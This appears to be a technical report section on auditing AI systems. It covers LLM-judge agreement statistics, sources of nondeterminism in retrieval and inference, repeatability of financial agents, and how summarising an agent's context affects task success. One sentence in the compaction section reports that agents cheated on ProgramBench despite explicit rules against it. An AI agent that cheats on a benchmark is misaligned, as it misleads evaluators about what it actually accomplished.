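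The judge classified 5.8% of the same 398 pairs as redundant with the Japanese prompt, but only 0.3% with an English translation. The rate also varied when no language model was used. A simple comparison of three-character sequences, which needs no word boundaries, gave 10.3% at one similarity threshold and 1.1% at a slightly higher one.

Anyone with the log and the verdicts could repeat the rest of the replay exactly, since it only adds up scores and deletes notes. New verdicts will be harder to get after 14 January 2027, when OpenAI plans to shut down this version of GPT-4o. An investigator will then generally need the saved verdicts or a different judge, which may judge some cases differently.

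### Two people who could not agree

To check the judge, two of the audit's authors independently labelled the same 100 pairs of notes. Their answers to the looser question were:

| | Coder B: redundant | Coder B: not redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: redundant | 9 | 27 |
| Coder A: not redundant | 15 | 49 |

The two coders agreed on 58 pairs. But coder A marked 36% of pairs as redundant and coder B 24%, so two people answering at random at those rates would agree on 0.36 × 0.24 + 0.64 × 0.76 = 57.3% of them. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement. Here kappa is (0.58 − 0.573)/(1 − 0.573) ≈ 0.02. Each coder marked many pairs as redundant that the other rejected, so they didn't disagree simply because one was stricter.

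The judge agreed with each coder somewhat better, with kappas of 0.28 and 0.29. On the 58 pairs where the coders agreed with each other, they accepted only 7 of the judge's 17 matches and saw a match in 2 of the 41 pairs it had rejected.

Ikeda and Ishikawa used these error rates to correct the replay. They repeatedly changed some of the judge's verdicts at random, at rates consistent with the human labels, and reran the merging routine each time.

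| Human reference | Pairs | Judge's miss rate | Corrected merge rate (95% interval) | Notes settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coders, where they agreed | 58 | 4.9% | 37.5% (22.0 to 55.7) | 5 |
| Coder A alone | 100 | 25.0% | 63.0% (53.3 to 69.0) | 11 |
| Coder B alone | 100 | 13.3% | 52.2% (39.1 to 60.9) | 9 |

The miss rate is the share of the judge's rejections that the human reference counts as matches. The merge rate goes up even though the coders rejected most of the judge's matches, because the judge had rejected 93% of all pairs, so even a low miss rate adds many matches. Of every 1,000 pairs, about 41 would be false matches to remove and about 45 would be missed matches to add.

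Those numbers nearly cancel, but a note needs only one match to merge. If the software compares a new note with ten stored ones and each comparison has a 4.9% chance of being a missed match, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.951¹⁰, or about 39%. Both this calculation and the correction assume that misses are independent. If they cluster on a few notes, the corrected rates are probably too high.

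The interval of 22.0% to 55.7% also leaves out some uncertainty, because it applies the error rates from the 58 agreed pairs to the 42 disputed pairs, which were presumably harder.

Results were no better for the strict question, on which the coders' kappa was 0.08. The coders agreed on 42 pairs and called seven of these the same discovery, but the judge matched none of the seven. The replay's single strict merge therefore shows how rarely this judge found repetition, and it isn't evidence that Lita rarely repeated itself.

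### Correcting a judge without a reliable answer key

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction for an imperfect judge. Let *p* be the share of cases the judge marks positive, *q*₁ the chance that it recognises a true positive and *q*₀ the chance that it recognises a true negative. Then

corrected rate = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

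If a judge marks 26% of cases positive, with *q*₁ = 0.8 and *q*₀ = 0.9, the corrected rate is 0.16/0.7, or about 23%. Lee and colleagues assume that the human labels are correct and that any disagreements between people have been settled.

Lita's coders are far from meeting that condition. Suppose coder B's labels were the truth and coder A were the judge. A found 9 of B's 24 redundant pairs and rejected 49 of the other 76, so the denominator is 0.375 + 0.645 − 1 ≈ 0.02. Dividing by 0.02 multiplies any error in the numerator by 50. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that corrected estimates become unstable when this denominator is small. Switching to another formula is often not enough, and Fiedler advises treating all the estimates with more caution.

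Ikeda and Ishikawa used simulation instead of this formula, but their correction also depends on the human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates based on unreliable labels measure agreement with the labeller, not correctness. Ikeda and Ishikawa therefore present their corrected rates as a sensitivity check and not as the true merge rate.

There may be no single true rate. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that an ambiguous question can have several correct answers, and that forcing people to choose one hides this. They propose letting people mark every answer they consider reasonable. In their test with ratings of toxic comments, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by their method. If Lita's coders had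 been able to mark both answers, the audit could have separated pairs that both coders found ambiguous from pairs on which they firmly disagreed. A clearer instruction might also have helped, but Ikeda and Ishikawa didn't test one.

### What a repaired Lita would have written

The replay also keeps the stream of notes fixed. In live use, merging would have changed the eight notes in the prompt and therefore what Lita wrote next, which could have become more or less repetitive. Ikeda and Ishikawa therefore describe the replay as a test of the matching rule, not a simulation of a repaired Lita. The repetition also depended on Lita's instructions, which gave two example openings for a note, and all but one of the 184 notes began with one of them.

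A live repair can show more than a replay, but it takes time. SuperLocalMemory's developers found that their system had filed all 188 memory lookups from one day under identifiers that its learning step could not use. Two days later, after the repair, all seven lookups had usable identifiers. The learned values still hadn't changed, so the developers report that they removed the obstacle but do not claim that the system learns.

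A higher merge rate does not mean a better memory either. Jayaram and colleagues condensed 290 lessons from an agent's past tasks in two ways and measured how many new tasks the agent then completed. Merging only near-duplicates left 191 guidelines and raised completion by 9.5 percentage points, while condensing the lessons to 12 general rules raised it by 2.9 points. A weaker model did best with about 29 guidelines selected from its own set of 199.

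They also found that a frequently repeated lesson can be wrong. One such lesson was to stop fetching results when a page held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had previously passed. Lita's confidence score would have had the same weakness, because it rises whenever a note recurs, whether or not the note is true.

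## Identical requests repeated: variation in document retrieval and model output

The Lita replay gave different results when the investigators reworded the question to the judge. Results can also differ when an investigator sends the same request again, so any comparison of inputs needs unchanged reruns.

Repeating a request to a system like the insurer's can produce a different result, either because the search selects different documents or because the model writes a different answer from the same documents. Tests suggest that the search returns the same documents as long as nobody updates anything, but that a model on an ordinary server often gives different answers to the same input.

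### How a search selects documents

Many systems search by meaning instead of by keyword. An embedding model turns each document into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software also embeds the user's question and retrieves the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Adding those documents to a language model's prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation.

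Comparing the question with every document is exact but slow. Approximate nearest-neighbour search is faster because it checks only some of the documents, but it occasionally misses a close one. A popular method, HNSW, links each document to some of its neighbours and follows the links to documents closer to the question. Another, IVF, sorts the documents into clusters and searches only the nearest clusters.

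Both methods can involve random choices when the software builds the index, which could make results differ. Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, tested this by building each type of index five times from the same stored embeddings, with the random seed fixed, and running the same queries. Every type returned the same documents in the same order each time. Searching on a graphics chip or splitting the collection across four machines made no difference. If a replayed search doesn't match the record, the investigator should first look for something that changed between the original search and the replay.

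### What changes the retrieved documents

Wang and colleagues ran 100 queries on an index of about 7,920 documents, added about 1,980 more documents, and ran the same queries again. On average, about 80% of the original top 50 documents were still in the top 50. For individual queries on the HNSW index, the figure ranged from 64% to 92%. The documents that remained kept their relative order, so the only change was that new documents had displaced some of the original ones.

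An exact search would probably have lost about as many results. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection, and if they were as relevant as the old ones, they would take about 20% of the places in the results. The 80% figure mostly reflects the size of this update and isn't a general rate for approximate search.

Changing the embedding model had a much larger effect. Wang and colleagues ran 100 queries on 5,000 documents with three models, using exact search so that only the model differed. BGE and E5, two models built for search, had 54% of their top 50 documents in common. Each shared less with the third, Qwen3-0.6B-Base (45% and 43%), perhaps because that is a general language model. The documents that two models both retrieved were also ranked in quite different orders. If an auditor replays an old search with a newer embedding model, about half of the retrieved documents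 in the prompt could differ from the originals.

Storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32 saves memory but can change which documents are retrieved. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) compares the ten nearest documents under each format, using exhaustive search. On a collection of text embeddings called DRAGON, the f16 format kept 99.94% of the original results and the coarser bf16 format kept 99.59%. For bf16, that is about one changed document in every 24 queries.

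Rounding the relevance scores can do more damage than rounding the embeddings. Between 0.5 and 1, bf16 can represent only steps of about 0.004, so scores of 0.9985 and 0.9995 both become 1. The software then breaks the tie arbitrarily, for instance by document ID. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, calculated how much the order of tied documents could change ranking quality for five models. On a 100-point scale, the gap between the best and worst order was 25.6 points for one model and between 1 and 5 points for the others. Computing only the final score in 32 bits reduced the largest gap to 1.1 points. Without that change, an investigator who reloads the documents under new IDs could retrieve different ones, even though every score is the same.

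HNSW adds documents one at a time and links each to documents already in the index. Loading the same collection in a different order produces different links, so the search may miss different documents. *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024) found that HNSW can be sensitive to insertion order, and warns about collections whose content shifts over time, such as the catalog of a shop that adds new product categories. Someone who restores an old collection from a backup and loads it alphabetically may not get the original search results. Restoring a saved copy of the index itself avoids this problem.

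### Why temperature zero does not fix the output

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt with the same retrieved text should produce the same answer.

It often doesn't, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions affects the rounding. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

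- (1,230 + 4) + 4 gives 1,230, because 1,234 rounds down to 1,230 both times.
- 1,230 + (4 + 4) gives 1,240, because 1,238 rounds up.

Real computers keep more digits, but their last digits vary in the same way.

The order of additions depends on other people's requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and its software divides the work according to the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. With one request, two processing units add two numbers each and then combine the results. With four requests, each unit takes whole requests and adds each one's numbers from left to right. For 1,230, 4, 4 and 4 on the three-digit computer, the first method gives 1,240 and the second gives 1,230. The difference looks random to users because they can't see or control how busy the server is.

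Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identifies this as the main reason answers vary at temperature zero. When a model is only generating text, its calculations normally don't depend on which parallel processor finishes first, and a server that receives exactly the same batch again gives exactly the same results. The unpredictable order in which processors finish, a common alternative explanation, therefore doesn't normally account for the variation.

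The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to calculations that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

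Small rounding differences rarely change a token, but one changed token affects everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in live batches. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, then quickly diverged. A one-word verdict should therefore be fairly stable unless two words are almost equally probable. A model that writes pages of reasoning before the verdict has many more chances to diverge.

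Eighty distinct texts may contain fewer than 80 different answers to the question that matters. Texts that give the birthplace as Queens and texts that give it as New York City are both correct, because Queens is part of the city. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes deciding before a run which properties of the output the next step will use, and treating outputs that share those properties as equivalent. For the insurer, these might be the verdict and the amount paid. An auditor who counts differing texts would overestimate how much the decisions vary, but could underestimate it by using a list of properties that omits something that later turns out to matter.

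### Deterministic serving in 2026

Keeping the order of additions constant slows a server, because its software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fixed-order method and 42 seconds with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for running language models on servers.

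Other tests found larger losses in speed. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second from a server handling 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the server had to use the slower calculations for all of them, and its speed fell to 415 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% on larger models.

Both groups designed methods with less overhead. LLM-42 generates text at normal speed, then recalculates recent tokens in groups of a fixed size and regenerates the text from the point of any mismatch. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need repeatable answers skip the check. CoRun processes each prompt alone, then fills every batch up to a fixed size with dummy entries so that the order of additions no longer depends on how many users are active. It produced 15% to 324% more output than the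 standard fix, but it is inefficient when few requests are running.

CoRun's repeatability test covered 32 prompts on each of three models but generated at most eight tokens per prompt, too few to catch a divergence like the one at token 103. However, the test also compared the probabilities of the chosen tokens, and these matched exactly. Matching probabilities are better evidence of repeatability than matching words, because rounding differences would normally change the probabilities long before they changed a word.

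vLLM, another widely used server program, already offers the standard fix as a beta feature, according to its documentation page *Batch Invariance*. Operators have to switch it on and need a suitable Nvidia chip, and the developers have tested it on a limited list of models.

CoRun's guarantee holds only if the model weights, hardware, software and the way the model is split across chips all stay the same. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes calculations that give identical results regardless of how many chips the model is split across, but a different type of chip could still change the answer.

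Deterministic serving helps an auditor reproduce a past answer only if it was already on when the system made the decision. Switching it on afterwards gives the same answer on every repeat, but that answer may not be the original one. Deterministic serving also hides how close the decision was, because a model that would approve 51% of the time and one that would approve 99% can both return "approve" on every repeat with the same seed. The auditor has to vary the seed to estimate those rates.

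### The same decision from different lookups

An agent calls its model many times, and each answer can change what it looks up next. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs on invented financial cases. The agents had two tasks, assessing suspicious transactions and handling data errors by fixing, escalating or quarantining them. The table gives the percentage of cases in which every run agreed, for some of the models tested.

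| Model and task | Runs per case | Decision | Set of tools | Order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, transactions | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, data errors | 3 | 94% | 76% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, transactions | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, transactions | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On data errors, Sonnet 4 usually reached the same decision but rarely took the same steps. On transactions, it used the same tools every time and varied only their order or the number of calls. GPT-OSS repeated its steps more often than its decisions, and in three cases it used the same tools in the same order but reached different decisions. Agreement on the decision, the tool order or the set of tools therefore doesn't imply agreement on the others, except that runs with the same tool order must also use the same set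 of tools.

The number of runs also affects these percentages. If an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10%, the chance that *k* independent runs all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ. That is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight, so the table's three-run rows look more stable than they would with eight.

In one case, a trade record contained a negative price, and all three Sonnet 4 runs were recorded as "quarantine". Only one of them also called the tool that escalates the problem to a person. The runs may not have all chosen "quarantine", because the test software also recorded that label whenever it couldn't read a decision, and the logs don't show when this happened.

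*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) repeated the two tasks in July 2026 with newer models and fuller records, including the agent's tool calls and their results. Each model ran each case three times. The next table gives the average share of runs that matched the most common result for their case.

| Compared item | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
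| Tool names, requests and results in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, the lowest possible value is 33%, so the last row shows little agreement. Some of the differences are trivial, since a reworded explanation counts as a different request. Others changed the evidence the model received. In one case, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always decided to escalate. But it worded its search for earlier fixes differently, and one run found nothing while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases.

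These figures reflect random word choice as well as batching, because the requests used the providers' default sampling settings. Two small models running on local computers, which had to use the same four tools in every case, repeated every step exactly in all 99 groups of runs with complete records, so this much variation isn't inevitable.

Agreement also depends on what the recorder captured. In a separate test, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs, and the runs still agreed perfectly with each other. Comparing the records with a second log, kept by the software that ran the tools, revealed all 48 deletions. Runs can also agree on a wrong decision. In the same test, one model decided three times not to escalate a discrepancy of 2,000 cents, although its rule required it to escalate anything of 1,000 cents or more.

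### What to store and how many runs to make

If the retrieved text is stored along with the document IDs, an investigator can rerun the model without repeating the search, so changes to the index can't affect the comparison. The investigator can then rerun the search separately to test why those documents were selected.

Testing document retrieval for variation requires a saved copy of the index, the exact versions of the embedding model and search software, and the same number format. Repeating the model runs requires the same model version, sampling settings and, where the operator controls them, server software and hardware. An agent's environment may also have its own random-number state to restore. Some of this is usually unavailable for a hosted model, so repeated runs are the only way to measure the remaining variation.

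To compare two inputs, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rates at which the model denies the claim with each. The number of runs per input is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a 20-point difference between 40% and 60%, *n* = 7.84 × 0.48/0.04 ≈ 95 runs per input. Outcomes vary less when rates are near 0 or 100%, so detecting a difference between 10% and 30% takes about 59 runs per input. The more conservative Fisher's exact test requires about 107 and 72 for the same two comparisons.

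Ten runs per input, as in the insurance example, are nearly enough to detect a difference as large as 90% against 40%. But they would have only about a 15% chance of detecting 60% against 40%, so finding no significant difference after ten runs is only weak evidence that the two rates are the same. Rare outcomes need even more runs. An answer that appears 0.8% of the time, like "New York City" in the Feynman test, takes 373 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

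The formula assumes that the investigator:

- tests one yes-or-no outcome and compares only two inputs;
- fixes the number of runs in advance instead of stopping when the result looks convincing;
- makes independent runs, which excludes cached answers and repeats with the same seed on a deterministic server;
- alternates between the two inputs, so that changes in server load or an unannounced model update affect both equally.

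Repeated runs may not be independent when building the input also involves chance. Suppose the insurer's software writes a new summary of the records each time, and the investigator makes 100 runs from five summaries, using each 20 times. Runs that share a summary will tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.1, the 100 runs provide only as much information about the summarising step as 100/(1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 34 independent runs. Writing a new summary for every run avoids this loss. If the audit concerns only the summary the model actually received, the investigator should reuse that summary in every run.

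## Summarised agent histories compared with full histories

An AI agent that works for hours produces more text than its model can take in at once, so its software replaces the older history with a summary. From then on, the summary is the agent's main record of what it has done. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how 197 of these replacements affected the agent's performance. At each one, they restored the environment and let the same agent continue nine times from the summary and nine times from the text it had replaced. The agent usually needed more steps with the summary. In 11 cases, its success rate was more than 50 percentage points lower with the summary than with the full text.

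### How summaries build on summaries

A model's length limit is also called its context window. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that agents produce several hundred thousand tokens on average in one run of a benchmark such as ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from scratch. They also report that software typically starts summarising when the window is 90% to 95% full. *Slipstream* (2026) describes systems that start well before that, because models become less accurate as their input grows, even if it still contains everything relevant.

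Let *zₜ* be the text the agent can see before step *t*, *aₜ* its action and *oₜ* the result. The software first adds the action and the result to the visible text:

*fₜ₊₁* = *zₜ* + (*aₜ*, *oₜ*)

It then compares the length of *fₜ₊₁* with a token budget *B*:

*zₜ₊₁* = *fₜ₊₁* if *fₜ₊₁* has at most *B* tokens

*zₜ₊₁* = *cₜ₊₁* if *fₜ₊₁* has more than *B* tokens

Here *cₜ₊₁* is a language model's summary of *fₜ₊₁*, the full context at that moment, and is no longer than *B*. Min and colleagues call this replacement "context compression".

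Suppose the budget is 4,000 tokens and the visible text has 3,800. A 600-token search result brings the total to 4,400, so the software replaces all the visible text with a 900-token summary. The next time the text exceeds the budget, the software will summarise that summary together with more than 3,100 tokens of new text.

Min and colleagues used the summary prompt from OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The prompt instructs the model to include the user's goal, constraints, progress, decisions, next steps and critical details. After the first summary, a second prompt instructs the model to update the existing summary with the new messages.

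*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each round of summarisation works on the output of an earlier round and can only lose more information. The agent can recover a lost fact only by looking it up again. Salle and colleagues measured the loss on ProgramBench, whose first message contains three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65.

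Yet summarising more often barely changed the scores of the two models with million-token windows. Their progress was saved in files they could reread, whereas the rules existed only in the conversation. (The lost rules did not explain the cheating in these runs, which began before the first summary.)

### Why comparing whole runs misleads

Min and colleagues ran an agent with and without summaries on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate through code, running each task three times. Summaries mainly made the agent less reliable on tasks it could still solve. As the budget shrank, the share of tasks solved in all three runs fell much faster than the share solved at least once.

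Comparing runs that use summarised histories with runs that use full histories can show how much compression harms performance overall. It can't show which summary caused a failure, because a run may contain several summaries and two runs from the same text can differ by chance.

An earlier method, ACON, gives a language model pairs of runs, one that succeeded with the complete history and one that failed with summaries, and asks it to improve the summary prompt. On AppWorld, the model added a rule that variables in the agent's program do not survive a session reset. But compression doesn't reset anything in AppWorld, so the variables were still there. The agent may only have lost track of their names.

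Min and colleagues blame this false rule on the comparison of whole runs, but their earlier work suggests another cause. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (August 2026), Min, Wu and colleagues compared summaries written at the same replacement, and the model revising the prompt still often produced the same false rule. They dealt with this by also showing the model the agent's instructions, which state that variables persist. Comparing summaries at the same replacement gives better evidence about which one did harm, but the model can still explain the harm incorrectly.

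### Two continuations from one state

In the September study, Min and colleagues restored the environment to its state at each replacement and continued the agent from either *f* or *c* until the task ended. They turned off later compression in both conditions so that no other summary could affect the result. They don't report checking that the restored environments ran as the originals had, although Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that even byte-identical snapshots can diverge.

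Let *R* be 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and let *L* be the number of steps it still takes. The study defines two effects:

outcome hazard = E[*R* | *f*] − E[*R* | *c*]

interaction burden = E[*L* | *c*] − E[*L* | *f*]

Outcome hazard is the expected success lost because of the summary, and interaction burden is the number of extra steps. Either can be negative if the agent does better with the summary.

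Suppose the agent succeeds in eight of nine continuations from the full context, averaging 12 steps, and in five of nine from the summary, averaging 15. The estimated hazard is 8/9 − 5/9 ≈ 0.33, and the burden is 3 steps. The standard error of the hazard is about 0.20, so chance could easily explain the difference. Extra steps matter even when the agent succeeds, because every run has a step limit and a slower agent is more likely to reach it.

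### What the 197 replacements did

The replacements came from 82 AppWorld runs, 15 of which had failed. Of the 67 replacements in the failed runs, 43 left the success rate unchanged, 20 lowered it and 4 raised it. Twelve of the failed runs had at least one harmful replacement, and 11 of those had only one or two. In the 67 successful runs, 27 of the 130 replacements lowered the success rate.

Replacements were therefore harmful 30% of the time in failed runs and 21% in successful ones, which is not a large difference. Blaming every summary in a failed run would usually be wrong. Looking only at failed runs would also miss the 27 of 47 harmful replacements that occurred in successful runs.

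Some of those 47 are probably noise. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time from either text, nine runs of each will show a positive hazard about a third of the time. But chance alone should produce about as many improvements as losses, and the failed runs had 20 losses and only 4 improvements. The 11 drops of more than 50 points are also hard to explain by chance, which would produce about three at most among 197 replacements.

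A bad summary can also have a hazard of zero. If the agent had already made a mistake it couldn't recover from, it would fail with either the full history or the summary, so no summary could lower its success rate. Some of the 43 neutral replacements in failed runs may have come after such a mistake.

Extra steps were much more common than lost success. The agent took more steps from the summary in 151 of the 197 cases, though only 12 replacements added more than five steps and three added more than ten. Min and colleagues report the same general pattern on OfficeBench (office tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email) and τ²-Bench Retail (customer service with a simulated customer), but the agent took more steps after 109 of 211 replacements on the first and 95 of 200 on the second. Both counts are close to half, roughly what we would expect if summaries didn't affect length, so the results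 support a general slowdown only on AppWorld. Large losses of success were also rare on OfficeBench and τ²-Bench Retail, where four and seven replacements, respectively, lowered success by at least 50 points.

Hazard and burden were almost uncorrelated on all three benchmarks, so an investigator can't use extra steps as a cheap substitute for measuring success.

In the August study, Min and colleagues ran 4,640 continuations of at most five actions each from 590 AppWorld replacements. Agents with the summary had about 11 more blocked or failed first actions per 100 continuations than agents with the full context. From the second action on, they also repeated more of their earlier calls. This fits the extra steps in the September study, since an agent that has lost a detail often has to fetch it again. The continuations were too short to measure whether the agents completed their tasks.

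### How the hazards add up

The hazards of single replacements add up exactly to the total loss from compression. Suppose a run contains *K* replacements. Let *V*₁ be the expected success if the agent continued from the full context at the first replacement and its software never summarised again. Define *V*₂ to *V*ₖ the same way for the later replacements, and let *R* be the actual result.

After the first replacement, the agent works from the summary, and nothing else is compressed until the second. Up to that point the run is the same as it would be with compression switched off. The expected success from the first summary therefore equals the average value of *V*₂, and the hazard of the first replacement is *V*₁ − *V*₂ on average. The same reasoning applies to every later replacement, and the last hazard is *V*ₖ − *R* on average. Adding them gives

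(*V*₁ − *V*₂) + (*V*₂ − *V*₃) + … + (*V*ₖ − *R*) = *V*₁ − *R*

Every middle term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Before the first replacement, an agent with compression and one without it behave identically. Averaged over all runs, including those that never need a summary, this gives

success without compression − success with compression = E[sum of outcome hazards]

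For example, suppose an agent would succeed 90% of the time without compression, and its expected success rate falls to 85% after the first summary, 55% after the second and 50% after the third. The hazards of the three summaries are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.05. They sum to 0.40, the total drop from 90% to 50%, and the second summary accounts for most of it.

The result closely resembles the performance difference lemma, a standard tool in reinforcement learning. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the lemma's first sources.

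The identity depends on several conditions:

- The agent, the tools and the step limit are the same with and without compression, and the restored state contains everything that affects what happens next.
- The agent is able to continue without compression. Min and colleagues set budgets of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, so there was room to go on. An agent whose real window is 95% full may run out of space before it finishes the baseline continuation.
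- The hazards are averages over runs made with the summary prompt under study. A new prompt leads the agent into different situations, where the old measurements may not apply.
- Success means whatever the benchmark scores. If the score ignores a broken rule, so does the hazard.

The identity also applies to true averages, so the hazards estimated for one run from a few noisy continuations per replacement may not add up to that run's actual loss.

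### Revising the summary prompt

Min and colleagues' method, PAIR, uses the paired continuations to improve the summary prompt. It starts with one pair of continuations for every replacement in a set of training runs. The half of the replacements with the worst results get a second pair, and the worst half of those get a third. PAIR keeps the replacements with an estimated hazard of at least 0.5 or a burden of at least five steps.

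A language model then compares the two texts and the continuations for each of these replacements and works out what the summary lost or distorted. It writes five candidate prompts that revise the instructions within the original prompt's sections. The researchers run the agent with each candidate on training tasks and choose the one with the highest success rate. They need this last step because of the third condition above.

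The table gives the percentage of test tasks that the agent solved in all three runs, when the summariser received only the agent's history.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Original prompt | Best ACON prompt | PAIR prompt | No compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 168 | 68.5 | 70.8 | 79.8 | 78.6 |
| OfficeBench | 95 | 65.3 | 68.4 | 70.5 | 75.8 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 40 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 72.5 |

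PAIR's advantage over ACON is convincing only on AppWorld, where it is 8.9 percentage points with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 15.5. The intervals for the other two benchmarks include zero. PAIR also needed more tokens, 40 to 91 million per prompt compared with 12 to 28 million for the basic version of ACON.

It is harder to tell how much of the AppWorld gain comes from the paired evidence, because PAIR also has to keep the original sections of the prompt, while ACON may rewrite everything. When the researchers made ACON keep the sections too, its result in the table's setting stayed at 70.8%. In a second setting, where the summariser was also given the agent's fixed instructions, the same restriction raised ACON from 72.6% to 78.0%, close to PAIR's 80.4%.

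One AppWorld task illustrates the kind of error PAIR finds. The user asked how much coworkers had paid them through the payment app Venmo since a certain date. The agent had found 36 payments totalling 1,676 but hadn't yet checked which senders were coworkers. The summary left out the restriction to coworkers and presented 1,676 as the answer. The agent gave the correct answer, 786, in all three continuations from the full context but in only one from the summary.

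The researchers then used the original prompt to generate three new summaries at the same point, and all three led to the wrong answer. Three summaries generated with the PAIR prompt, which includes instructions to keep every restriction in the task and mark inferences as tentative, all led to the right answer. With three summaries per prompt, even this complete split gives a *p*-value of 0.10 in Fisher's exact test, but the text of the summaries also shows how the error arose.

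Min and colleagues repeated this test for 13 replacements that the new instructions were based on. The problem recurred with the original prompt and disappeared with the new one in only four cases. Three summaries that had lowered the success rate contained errors that did not recur with the original prompt. Judging a prompt therefore requires several summaries written from the same state.

### The full context and the complete history

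At the first replacement, the full context *f* is the complete history. At every later one, *f* begins with an earlier summary, so it differs from the complete history. In the August study, Min and colleagues measured the effect of this difference by sampling the agent's next action 24 times from each of several texts. They compared the actions using total variation distance, which is 0 if two texts lead to the same mix of actions and 1 if the actions never overlap. The distance from the complete history was 0.149 when the agent had the previous summary plus the new messages in full, and 0.233 when the new messages had been summarised too. Much of the departure from the complete history was therefore already present in the baseline *f*.

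If the first summary drops a rule, the rule is missing from both texts at the tenth replacement, so the tenth hazard will not include the effect of losing it. That omission is right for judging the tenth summary alone, and the telescoping sum depends on it. If the investigator in the earlier example had used the complete history as the baseline each time, and success from it had stayed at 90%, the three losses would have been 0.05, 0.35 and 0.40. These add up to 0.80, twice the actual loss. Each figure is still useful on its own because it measures the combined loss from all the summaries so far.

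In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped one successful run of each task partway through and had twelve models each summarise the complete history up to that point to about a tenth of its length. When the agent continued from these summaries, it completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser.

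The summaries may not account for all of that drop. Chen and colleagues allowed each continuation only as many actions as the original run had left, so an agent that needed one extra action failed. Continuing from the full history under the same limit would show how many failures the limit alone causes.

They also tested continuations with neither history nor summary. When coding tasks were stopped a quarter of the way through, the agent solved 66.7% with nothing and 64.0% with a summary. When they were stopped three-quarters of the way through, it solved 71.9% with nothing and 86.1% with a summary. The agent could see its earlier edits in the code, so it could often manage without a summary early on. A summary can do better than this baseline and still lose much of the information in the full history.

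The complete history isn't necessarily the best input. In *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026), models that received only the relevant evidence, about 1% of the text, were 15.6 percentage points more accurate than models that received everything. A summary with no hazard may still be worse than another summary of the same length.

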